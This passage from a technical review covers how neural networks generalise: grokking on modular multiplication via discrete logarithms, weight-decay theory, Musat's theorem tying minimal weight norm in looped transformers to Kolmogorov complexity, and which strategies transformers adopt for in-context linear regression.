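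A similar question arose over multiplication modulo a prime. Networks grok this task too, but earlier analyses found that the solutions used all frequencies at once, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, those analyses used the wrong set of waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
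|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The exponents are called discrete logarithms, and they turn multiplication into addition on a circle. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the network's embeddings contained only a few frequencies and its hidden units fell into clear groups. A solution that looks complicated may therefore be simple in a different description, just as the Kolmogorov complexity of a small table depends on the choice of machine.

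### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues, and later Thilak and colleagues, observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent also has an implicit bias towards efficient solutions, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why networks take longer to grok with less weight decay but can sometimes grok with none.

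This suggestion is plausible because Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent maximises the margin in linear classifiers without any penalty on the weights. For a fixed weight norm, a larger margin means a larger lead for the correct answer, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that other researchers have proved that the trigonometric solution maximises the margin. Linear classifiers also approach the maximum margin extremely slowly, which fits the longer delay. But nobody has shown that this effect causes grokking in the transformers discussed here, and they were trained with a version of Adam, whose implicit bias can differ from gradient descent's.

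Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking on modular addition without some form of regularisation. Weight decay worked, and so did dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. Dropout rates of 20% and 50% both led to grokking in all three seeds. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values never did, although it also keeps weights small. The researchers speculate that the algorithm requires computation spread over many units, which dropout and weight decay encourage and this penalty discourages. They tried only three strengths of the penalty, so it may work at others.

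### Shrinking the weights after the data are fitted

Several papers explain the delay with a more general argument about weight decay. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that gradient descent with very small steps splits into two phases as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay and settle where the loss has zero slope. They then drift among such points in the direction that reduces the weight norm, over a time proportional to 1/λ, so halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

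*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the idea with a model that has three weights and should learn to add three numbers. Its only training example is the input (1, 1, 1) with the output 3, so any weights that add up to 3 fit it. If training starts from (2, 0, −2), gradient descent changes all three weights equally, and they quickly reach (3, 1, −1). This solution fits the example, but for 2 + 5 + 1 it gives 10 instead of 8.

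Weight decay now pulls every weight towards zero. If their total falls below 3, the error pushes all three back up by the same amount, so the total stays almost fixed while the differences between the weights shrink. The weights end very close to (1, 1, 1), the exact fit with the smallest norm, which adds any three numbers correctly. With squared error and λ = 0.01, the training error shrinks about 300 times as fast as the differences do, so test error stays high long after the model has fitted its training example. Test error then falls gradually, so this model explains the delay but not the sudden jump.

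This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' observation that the weight norm of their networks fell after the networks had fitted the training sums. But the theorem assumes that training without weight decay would converge to finite weights. With cross-entropy loss, the weights can instead keep growing, as they do in linear classifiers. Boursier and colleagues' experiments use regression tasks, where this problem does not arise.

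The choice of optimiser is another gap. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) tries to cover SGD, AdamW and two newer optimisers together by proving that, if the gradients are bounded, they all satisfy

new squared norm ≤ (1 − λ) × old squared norm + ρ,

where ρ is a bounded allowance for the growth that the gradients cause. This keeps the squared norm from staying above about ρ/λ. By itself, though, the inequality doesn't imply that the weights move towards the smallest norm that fits the data, which is what the explanation of grokking needs.

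Even a complete proof that training minimises the weight norm would not explain why the smallest-norm solution generalises. In the three-weight model, it generalises because the true rule gives all three inputs equal weight. If the rule were to return the first number, the same training example would have the answer 1, and the weights would drift to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is wrong for most inputs. For modular addition, Varma and colleagues' measurements indicate that the algorithm needs a smaller weight norm than a large table. A more general explanation would need a link between weight norm and program length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves such a link for one class of networks.

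## Small weights and short programs: a theorem about looped networks

In modular addition, the algorithm replaced the memorised table because it needed a smaller weight norm. Musat proves a general link between small weights and short programs for looped transformers whose weights have constant precision. When a function f is very complex, the smallest weight norm such a network needs to compute f depends almost entirely on K(f), the length of the shortest program for f.

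### One block, applied over and over

A looped transformer applies a single block, made of an attention layer and a feedforward layer, as many times as the task requires, instead of using a fixed stack of layers. Musat's version adds a blank position to the end of its sequence after each pass. The first position shows whether to output a symbol, which symbol, and whether to stop.

Looping and the growing sequence together let the network run any program. The usual proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules uses the symbol under the head and the machine's current state to determine the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. In the looped transformer, each position in the sequence represents one cell of the tape, and the position under the head also stores the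 state. During each pass, the attention layer copies in the contents of the neighbouring cells and the feedforward layer applies the rules. If the head moves right, the next position takes over the state, using the contents copied from its left neighbour. The tape never runs out, because the sequence grows by one position per pass and the head moves by at most one.

Constant precision means that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and has an absolute value no greater than a fixed maximum. With a step of 1/4 and a maximum of 1, a weight has nine possible values. Without this restriction, the digits of a single weight could hold a whole program. Similarly, a single parameter gives the family of sine curves infinite capacity. A small norm would then put no limit on the program's length.

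Musat adds up |w|^p over all the weights, where p can be any number from 1 upwards, and p = 2 gives the sum of squares that weight decay uses. Dividing by δ^p makes the smallest non-zero weight count as one unit. Let N(f) be the fewest units with which a looped transformer of any width can compute f. The theorem is that

N(f) ÷ [K(f) / log2 K(f)] → 1 as K(f) → ∞.

If the shortest program has 2^20 bits, or about a million, the formula gives 2^20/20, which is about 52,400 units.

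The choice of p makes no difference here, although it did in the two-weight model. When weights are squared, spreading one weight over many tiny ones lowers the norm. But with constant precision, no non-zero weight can be smaller than δ, so the lowest-norm networks for complex functions consist mostly of weights of size δ. Each of these norms then roughly measures the number of non-zero weights.

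### Listing the weights as a program

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A network with a norm of N units has at most N non-zero weights. A neuron (hidden unit) whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing, so Musat removes it, leaving at most about N neurons.

The program then lists the non-zero weights. It first gives the number in each row of each weight matrix, which takes only a few bits per weight on average. For each weight, it gives the column, which takes about log2 N bits, and the value, which takes a few more. A fixed-length simulator turns this list back into a working network. The whole program has about N·log2 N bits, so K(f) cannot be larger than that.

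For example, if we ignore the few extra bits per weight, a list of 65,536 weights with 16-bit addresses has 2^20 bits, so a function with K = 2^20 needs at least 65,536 units. The theorem's formula gives 52,400 because it divides by 20 instead of 16. The ratio of the two figures approaches 1 slowly as K grows.

### Storing a program in the pattern of zeros

The other half of the proof packs a program of n bits into about n/log2 n weights. It stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights, because each weight has only a fixed number of possible values, too few to hold that much. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with exactly two non-zero weights, both equal to δ, has 120 possible patterns, so the choice of pattern stores nearly seven bits. In a larger matrix, each weight has more possible positions, so its position stores more bits. Musat uses a matrix with about n/(log2 n)² rows and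 columns, in which each non-zero weight stores about log2 n bits when n is large.

The network also has to read this pattern out of its own weights. One group of neurons marks the current row with a 1 and all other rows with 0, and another group does the same for the columns. Multiplying the matrix by the column marker picks out the current column. For each entry w in that column, the network computes

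ReLU(w + δ·(row marker) − δ).

This gives w in the current row and, because w is at most δ, zero in every other row. The sum over the rows is therefore the entry that the markers point to. On the next pass, the column marker moves along by one, and at the end of a row the row marker moves too.

This reader needs about 11b weights for a matrix with b rows and columns, which becomes negligible compared with the size of the stored pattern as the program grows. The rest of the network, which writes the entries onto the simulated tape, decodes them and runs the program, is the same size for every program.

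### The formula at a million bits

The formula is accurate only in the limit of large n, and a million bits is far from that limit. For n = 2^20, Musat's construction uses a 2,622 × 2,622 matrix with about 387,000 non-zero weights, over seven times the 52,400 units the formula predicts. A better choice of matrix size lowers the total to about 170,000 units when δ is 1, not counting the decoder and the simulated machine. With finer precision, the reader adds far more to the norm, because most of its weights have size 1. If δ is 1/1,024 and p is 2, each of those weights counts as 2^20 units, twenty times the predicted norm of the whole network.

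The theorem therefore gives no usable number for modular addition, whose rule fits in a short program, but it agrees in direction with the measurements by Varma and colleagues. A table of D random answers modulo 113 has a K of about 6.8·D bits, so its smallest norm should grow almost in proportion to D, while the norm for the algorithm stays the same. Their transformers had no loop, so the measurements support the theorem only by analogy.

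### Weight decay at the global optimum

Training with weight decay of strength λ minimises the loss plus λ times the norm of the weights. Under the universal prior, the most probable function minimises the loss in bits plus K(f). Musat proves that the two minima compress the data about equally well in the limit if λ has the right size.

In the example, 52,400 units of norm represent 2^20 bits of program, so weight decay should add a penalty of 20 bits to the loss for each unit. In general, the penalty per unit should be close to the logarithm of the best total description length, which is the length of the program plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Nobody knows this length in advance, but a rough estimate is enough, because an estimate twice the true length raises the penalty only from 20 bits to 21. With much weaker decay, the network can memorise noise, and with much stronger decay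 it may fail to learn real patterns.

The guarantee concerns the total description length, and the two minima can be different functions. If the labels contain no noise and the network must fit them exactly, no calibration is needed. The ratio between the K of the smallest-norm fit and the smallest possible K then approaches 1 as the task gets more complex.

These results apply to the global optimum over all widths and weight settings. Practical training uses a fixed architecture. Large models are also usually trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient and so does not minimise this sum exactly.

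Musat also derives a bound that applies to the network training finds, even if that network isn't optimal. If a looped transformer with norm N fits n random examples and always halts, then with high probability its error on new data is at most about N·log2 N / n, plus smaller terms. For N = 52,400, the bound needs at least 16 million examples to guarantee an error below 5%. The bound doesn't depend on how many zero weights the network has, so it can cover networks with far more weights than examples.

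### Random weights in ever wider networks

Musat has negative but incomplete results on whether random looped transformers produce functions according to the universal prior. One might expect them to, because random weights gave simple Boolean functions far more often than complex ones. If every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution, then as the network grows without limit, the expected number of non-zero weights either approaches a finite number or also grows without limit.

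If the average number of non-zero weights approaches a finite number as networks grow, almost no network ever outputs a symbol or halts. To output anything, a network needs a neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output, and the same goes for halting. Such a neuron is very unlikely when a few non-zero weights are scattered over a huge number of places. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a million, at most 2% of networks ever output a symbol or halt. With the same average among 100 million, at most 0.02% do. The universal prior, by contrast, gives every short program a fixed share of the probability.

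If the expected number grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero, so the small networks in the theorem almost never turn up. But a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, because many of its weights may have no effect on the output. Musat leaves open whether random weights could give a useful prior over programs in this case. The result shows that the theorem about the smallest norm doesn't link random weights to the universal prior, but it doesn't rule out other links.

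A second obstacle arises if we skip the random weights and directly assign each function a probability proportional to 2^(−N(f)). At K = 2^20, each function contributes about 2^(−52,400) to the total, but there are roughly 2^1,048,576 functions of that complexity. The total over all functions is infinite, even with a base larger than 2, so no such probability distribution exists. This is a more extreme version of the problem with the prior 2^(−K/2), where a penalty with a simple optimum is still far too weak to make a typical sample simple.

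All of this is consistent with the measurements on Boolean functions. Those networks had a fixed depth and always gave an answer after one pass, so they could not fail by never halting. They also had continuous weights, and most had a fixed, modest width. Standard initialisation draws smaller weights for wider layers, so rounding with a fixed δ would eventually set nearly all of them to zero as width grows. Without rounding, many tiny weights still add up to a useful signal, which is why the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks assigns probabilities to a wide range of functions.

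### Universal induction as a standard

Ebtekar and colleagues approach the universal prior from the other direction, first asking which learner would generalise best with unlimited computation and then considering whether networks resemble it.

The ideal learner averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of k bits a weight of at least about 2^(−k). It therefore assigns the data at least about 2^(−k) times the probability that the program does. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the data, the learner's total loss exceeds the program's by at most about k bits, whatever the data. For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the difference averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

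This guarantee is weak against a long program that uses a lot of background knowledge, so Ebtekar and colleagues let all programs consult the information the learner already has, such as software libraries and a copy of the web. A rival program can then beat the learner by at most about the number of bits of information its code adds about the data, beyond what those sources provide. A program containing the test answers would beat the learner easily, but nobody could write it without knowing the answers.

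Ebtekar and colleagues offer this as a reason to favour short programs without assuming that the world is simple. Past success can't justify that preference, because choosing a bias from experience is itself a learning problem. If we replace the rows in the three-bit example with whole tasks, the same count shows that equal weights give no information about the next task. Ebtekar and colleagues promise only that no accessible alternative will predict much better than short programs, not that short programs will predict well.

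This is an incomplete explanation of why neural networks generalise. The paper's title states that understanding generalisation "requires" universal induction, but its main theorem shows that universal induction is enough to compete with any accessible predictor. A network that classifies photographs may do well with a much narrower bias. Networks also cannot have the full guarantee, because they are computable. For every computable predictor, there is another that takes about as long to run, confidently predicts the opposite and outperforms it by an unlimited amount on some data. Ebtekar and colleagues say there is only preliminary evidence that current systems approximate their ideal.

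### When running time counts

K(f) does not measure how long a program runs, and the networks in Musat's proof are extremely slow. They read one matrix entry per pass, so the network for a million-bit program makes about 6.9 million passes for every input before it starts to run the program.

A network of fixed depth can run only a fixed number of steps. A short program can decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected by repeating one step until nothing changes, but the transformers that Ye and colleagues analysed can detect connections only up to 3^L edges long with L layers. Similarly, a program that breaks a code by trying all 2^100 keys may be only a few hundred bits long, but no network that anyone could build can carry out that search in a fixed number of layers. The network would need a faster method or a stored table of answers. A preference for small networks of fixed depth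 is therefore at most a preference for programs that are both short and fast.

Taking running time into account can reverse which of two programs counts as simpler. Leonid Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. A 300-bit program that takes 2^40 steps scores 340, while a 320-bit program that takes 2^10 steps scores 330, so the longer program counts as simpler. The measure is computable because a search can stop running a program once its running time alone rules it out.

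Running time adds more to the size of a circuit, because a circuit needs a separate gate for every operation. A loop that runs a million times becomes a million copies of its body. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) connects circuit size to the weights of networks with residual connections, and points out that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program mainly when the running time is much longer than the program.

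A circuit can only approximate a function with real-valued outputs, so Jacot studies how fast the smallest circuit grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. His approach works for functions whose smallest circuit grows more than fourfold each time ε halves. For such functions, a circuit for the average of many functions needs few more gates than circuits for the separate functions. This property, a form of convexity, could help gradient descent, because convex problems have no bad local minima. For the usual problem of finding a smallest circuit, no known method is much better than trying every possibility.

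The norm Jacot uses differs from the one in weight decay. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the sizes of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the output. If this norm is R, one can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections without changing the output by more than about ε. The remaining network is small enough to convert into a circuit. In the other direction, he builds networks out of circuits.

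The two directions do not match as closely as in Musat's theorem. Converting a circuit to a network and back can square its size, so if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm guarantees only a circuit with about a million gates, even ignoring constant factors. The norm also penalises abrupt jumps, including ones that a tiny circuit can compute. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether practical optimisers minimise this norm, and Jacot leaves proving that gradient descent converges for future work.

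### Finding the optimum

For looped transformers, no algorithm can always find the network with the smallest norm. Such an algorithm would give lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity that grow without limit, which no algorithm can do. This is a worst-case result, so training might still find that network on the tasks people care about, but Musat's theorem does not describe the path that training takes.

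In the online discussion among Lucius and colleagues, Dmitry suggests that training favors efficient solutions only among those it can reach by small changes to the network's current solution. On this view, training can find a compact algorithm only if useful intermediate stages connect it to a random start. Otherwise, training may settle on a less compact solution that gives the same answers and can be built in stages.

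Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, separated how good an objective is from how hard it is to minimise. Their objective is the number of bits needed to send the training labels to someone who already has the inputs, rather than a weight norm. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. They prove that, as a transformer's number of layers and context length grow, the smallest achievable total for some objectives of this kind comes within a constant of the best that any such scheme could achieve. The constant doesn't depend on the data. In their construction, a series of learned tokens holds a program and the remaining weights run it. The layers limit how long the program can run and the context limits its memory, so the result compares a transformer of a given size only with programs that stay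 within those limits.

Shaw and colleagues also designed a version of the objective that gradient descent can optimise, in which weights have short descriptions if they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had built a solution by hand. The hand-built network had a short description, generalised well and scored well on the objective. Standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find a similar solution, so the problem was in the optimisation rather than the objective.

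## Linear regression in context: predicting which algorithm a transformer adopts

Training may not reach the network that would be best for a task. Linear regression from examples in the input is a good setting for studying which solution training reaches, because the competing solutions can be written as formulas. Researchers can compare a transformer's predictions with those of each formula throughout training and try to predict which formula it will match.

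The transformer reads a list of inputs and outputs, x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on, followed by a new input whose output it must predict. Each list follows one linear rule, y = w·x, sometimes with added noise. The coefficients w define the task and differ from list to list. The network's weights don't change while it reads, so to solve a new task they have to implement a learning algorithm that estimates w from the examples. This ability is called in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studied it with 20 coefficients per task and used least squares as the best possible baseline.

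Suppose there is only one coefficient, the slope, and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 5). Three standard algorithms give different answers:

| Algorithm | Estimated slope | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1·3 + 2·5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 13 / (5 + 1) = 2.17 | 6.5 |
| One gradient step from zero, step size 0.05 | 2 · 0.05 · 13 = 1.3 | 3.9 |

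Least squares minimises the squared error on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared slope, which pulls the estimate towards zero and makes it less sensitive to noise. With several coefficients, the division becomes a matrix inversion, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X is one input. A single gradient step skips the inversion, so it is easier to compute but less accurate.

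### Depth and noise

To show what transformers can represent, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) constructed weights in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that carry out one gradient step on one example. This construction uses a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to d, the number of coefficients. A second construction updates a ridge solution with one more example, but its width grows with d². Repeating either step takes more layers.

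They then trained transformers on noise-free tasks with eight coefficients. They compared the predictions when the network had seen too few examples to determine the task, because different algorithms can then give different answers.

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, although the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

When several rules fit the examples, least squares here means the one with the smallest norm. Akyürek and colleagues drew the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero, so this rule is also the best guess. The small-norm solutions that gradient descent reached in the two-weight model had a different cause.

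The change with depth probably reflects what shallow networks can represent. Least squares has the lowest expected loss on these tasks, so a shallow network that does something else has a higher training loss. But the constructions only show what is sufficient, so they don't prove that a shallow network can't compute least squares. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with a width of 16 for eight coefficients and 32 for sixteen, which is less than the second construction would need. Training might also have missed a better solution, although the researchers searched over widths and numbers of attention heads at each depth.

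Noise in the data changed the algorithm in a different way, by changing which predictor has the lowest loss. A large network could represent all of these predictors, and with more noise its predictions matched ridge regression with a larger λ. At every setting tested, the λ that best matched the network was the optimal one, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients.

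Akyürek and colleagues trained small probe networks to read intermediate quantities from a transformer's internal signals, because a transformer can match the textbook method's predictions without computing them the same way. The probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the estimated coefficients from about layer 12, the order in which the textbook formula computes them. This is preliminary evidence that the transformer follows the formula, since its signals can contain quantities it doesn't use.

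### Recalling known tasks or solving new ones

Akyürek and colleagues drew new coefficients for every list. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead used a fixed set of tasks, with new inputs and noise each time. This makes a second strategy possible, which is to remember the tasks and work out which one produced the examples. The recall strategy gives each known task a weight of

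exp(−squared error on the examples / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Ridge regression, the general strategy, has the lowest possible loss on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

Suppose the known slopes are 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25 and a new task has a slope of 2.2. After ten examples with x = 1 and y = 2.2, ridge regression estimates 2.15. Recall estimates 3.00, because 3 is the known slope closer to 2.2, and more examples increase the probability it assigns to 3.

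With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer made predictions like those of recall and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also varied the amount of training, and found that its effect reversed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training made the network more like recall below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though recall would still have had a lower training loss there.

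A lack of room to store the tasks could explain part of this, but not all of it. A smaller network with half the depth and half the width, and so roughly an eighth as many weights, had a threshold about an eighth as high, between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making this small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the larger network had no effect. The larger network also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of recall, in which each stored task was replaced by a small cloud of similar ones, so it was doing more than remembering the tasks imprecisely.

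Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Each doubling of the number of coefficients, from 8 to 16 to 32, only about doubled the threshold. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network didn't need to see tasks close to every new one.

### The odds between two strategies

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for predicting which strategy a network will use. The formula treats training as if it applied Bayes' rule to two candidates, recall and the general strategy. The general strategy has a higher prior because its description is shorter, but the evidence favours recall, which predicts the training data better.

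For a network trained for N steps on D tasks, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of recall is

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_recall^β − K_general^β).

ΔL is the difference between the two strategies' average losses on the training tasks. Each K is an estimate of a strategy's Kolmogorov complexity, found by compressing its program together with any data it needs. The recall program needs a table of all the tasks, so K_recall grows with D. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The network's prediction should be a mixture of the two strategies' predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on recall and the rest on the general strategy.

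The first term measures the evidence. An ideal learner would gain ΔL from every example, but networks learn less efficiently. Their excess loss at step n is typically proportional to 1/n^α. Summing this over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective number of examples. The second term comes from a prior proportional to 2^(−K^β), which is the universal prior when β is 1.

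To see how the formula works, take invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.25, γ = 3 and ΔL = 0.01. Let the general program take 10,000 bits and the recall program, with its table, 160,000. The fourth roots of these numbers are 10 and 20, so the prior odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the general strategy. The evidence multiplies the odds for recall by e^(0.03·√N):

| Training steps | Evidence for recall | Resulting odds | Weight of recall |
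|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 to 1 | 51 to 1 for the general strategy | 2% |
| 40,000 | 403 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for the general strategy | 28% |
| 90,000 | 8,103 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 for recall | 89% |

The odds are even after about 53,000 steps. In general, the crossover comes when the two terms are equal, at

N* = [ln 2 · (K_recall^β − K_general^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose there are more tasks, so that the recall program takes 810,000 bits, whose fourth root is 30. Because the tasks are packed more closely, recall and the general strategy give more similar predictions, so let ΔL fall to 0.005. The crossover then moves to about 850,000 steps. The recall program is five times as long as before, but the network takes 16 times as long to adopt it. If ΔL becomes tiny, the crossover may come too late for any practical training run to reach, which could look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

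### Three constants for eleven training runs

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression and two other problems. In one, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. In the other, it labels an item, either from labelled examples in the input or from memory. For each combination of settings, they trained small transformers at 11 levels of task diversity, from 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted the three constants separately for each combination, using 80% of the pairs of N and D and keeping the other 20% for testing. An earlier method fitted a separate mixture for every pair, which would have taken over 900 constants for many of these combinations.

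The formula closely matched the networks on both the fitted and the held-out pairs. Across 72 combinations of settings, it explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions. The average agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The calculated weight of recall correlated at 0.98 or above with a direct measure of whether a network was closer to recall or to the general strategy.

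Removing either exponent made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicted that networks would switch to recall much too early. Without β, the penalty for complexity was far too strong. In the worked example, setting β to 1 would make the prior odds against recall 2^150,000 to 1, and the predicted crossover would come after about 12 trillion steps.

Held-out pairs from the same grid mostly test whether the formula can fill gaps between known results. Predicting the results of longer training is a harder test. The researchers trained networks on 256 urns for two million steps and on 512 urns for ten million, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. The crossover time grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula implies, but in the longest runs the networks switched to recall more slowly than the formula predicted.

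The formula describes the effect of model size less convincingly. Networks with wider feedforward layers used recall more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less. But they fitted β separately for each width, so the formula summarises the effect of width but did not predict it.

### General solutions that fade

For an intermediate number of training tasks, the formula implies that a network will first solve new tasks and later lose that ability. The order was reversed in modular addition, where the network first memorised a table and then moved to an algorithm that fitted the training examples equally well with a lower weight norm. In linear regression, the general strategy has a shorter description but a higher training loss, so its advantage shrinks as evidence accumulates.

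Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this in two-layer networks with 2.65 million weights. They recorded each network's predictions throughout training and looked for the main directions in which the predictions varied, without specifying recall or ridge regression in advance. The second direction followed the difference between these two strategies. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks' predictions moved towards ridge regression before ending near recall. These results suggest that researchers did not simply impose the contrast between the two strategies on the data. But the first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so the predictions also changed in other ways.

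Carroll and colleagues explain the fading by a similar trade-off between loss and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many effective parameters a trained network uses. Its advantage over a compressed program is that it reflects the architecture. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the coefficient can't be calculated directly for an idealised strategy, so it supports only a qualitative account.

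Other tasks show the same order. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes it in classification, where accuracy on new classes starts high and slowly declines as the network comes to rely on stored answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and compared networks with four predictors, two that recall training sequences and two that generalise. With few training tasks, the network moved from a cruder form of recall to a better one. In other runs, the better of the two general predictors appeared for a while before the network gradually shifted to recall.

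Researchers disagree about whether the general solution always fades eventually. Raventós and colleagues trained their small networks for two million steps and found that, above the threshold, they kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim false. In their own experiments, networks trained on many tasks got closer to both ridge regression and recall, but approached recall faster, which is compatible with the earlier finding. The evidence that such networks would eventually abandon ridge regression is an extrapolation from this trend.

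### What the fit does and does not test

A formula that compares only two strategies can't detect a third. Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the start of training, when neither strategy describes the network well, and begin their analysis once a mixture of the two comes close to the network's predictions. They found that other candidates, such as always predicting the average, soon did worse than these two. The four-predictor experiment shows that this won't hold for every task. When there were many tasks, it was also hard to tell which of the two cruder predictors a network was using, because both gave nearly uniform predictions.

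The complexity estimate also needed adjusting. In three classification settings, networks used recall more than the formula predicted when there were few tasks. The two programs compressed to about the same size, but memorising a few items was evidently easier for the transformers than copying a label from the input. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general program by five in these settings, which improved the fit but still gave recall too little weight in some cases. They chose this correction after seeing the behaviour it was meant to explain, so these settings don't count as independent support.

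Elsewhere, the fit shows that recall becomes harder to adopt as the number of tasks grows, but it can't show that program length is the reason. Most of the growth in K_recall comes from the table, so the penalty is close to a power of the number of tasks. The weight norm needed to store the table, or the time needed to learn it, could grow similarly. A better test of program length would compare tables with the same number of tasks but different compressibility.

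The results also don't support the universal prior, since the formula needs a much weaker penalty. A prior of 2^(−K^β) with β below 1 can't be extended to all functions because their total weight would be infinite, as with the prior based on weight norm in Musat's analysis. The total is finite here only because there are two candidates.

The derivation of the evidence term also has a gap. It defines γ as a constant divided by a strategy's average loss, but then uses the same γ for both strategies. If each strategy had its own γ, the average losses would cancel and the evidence would favour neither. The term is therefore better seen as a plausible formula that fits well than as a consequence of Bayes' rule.

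With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped at a mixture of recall and the general strategy, although the formula implies that recall should eventually take over. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs. In one regression experiment, this worked when the rate had first risen to its peak over 500 steps, but failed when the rise took 5,000. Optimiser details that the formula omits can therefore change which strategy a network ends up with.

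### Fading without a competition

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) explain the fading without assuming that two strategies compete. They study kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. This similarity measure is fixed in advance, so the model can't develop separate internal mechanisms for recall and ridge regression.

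As the amount of data grows, such a model learns the recall solution in stages, from simple polynomials to complicated ones. It first learns the average training task. It then learns terms of degree three, such as an earlier input times its output times the new input, which is also the form of a single gradient step. These terms depend on the mean and spread of the training tasks. A modest sample of tasks has nearly the same mean and spread as the distribution it came from, so at this stage the model also works on new tasks. On this account, the general solution is a partly learned version of the recall solution. Later terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the predictions towards the nearest training task.

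Turnbull and Simon calculated this progression from the kernel and the data, without fitting constants to training runs. For a problem with five coefficients and 16 tasks, the errors they calculated closely matched experiments on up to 50,000 training sequences. They extended the curves to a trillion sequences, which is too many to test experimentally.

They also tested the idea on transformers, which can develop new internal features. They kept the number of tasks fixed but removed the finer statistical details that distinguish the training tasks from a normal distribution. The transformers then took much longer to start recalling tasks. A table of the same number of tasks should take about as many bits to store, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could explain the delay only if the loss difference ΔL had shrunk. Measuring ΔL in these runs would show whether it shrank enough.

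## Larger models on the same data: whether they choose simpler solutions

In the in-context regression experiments, networks with wider feedforward layers relied more on recalling their training tasks, even though recall has the longer program. A well-known argument implies instead that the larger of two models trained on the same data finds the simpler solution. The argument starts from double descent, in which test error falls as models grow, rises near the size at which a model can just fit its training data, and then falls again.

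### One, two and three weights

A linear model with three weights is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that each input has three numbers and that there are two training examples:

| Example | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The smallest model has a weight for x1 only, the next adds a weight for x2, and the largest has weights for all three inputs. When several settings of the weights fit the data equally well, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

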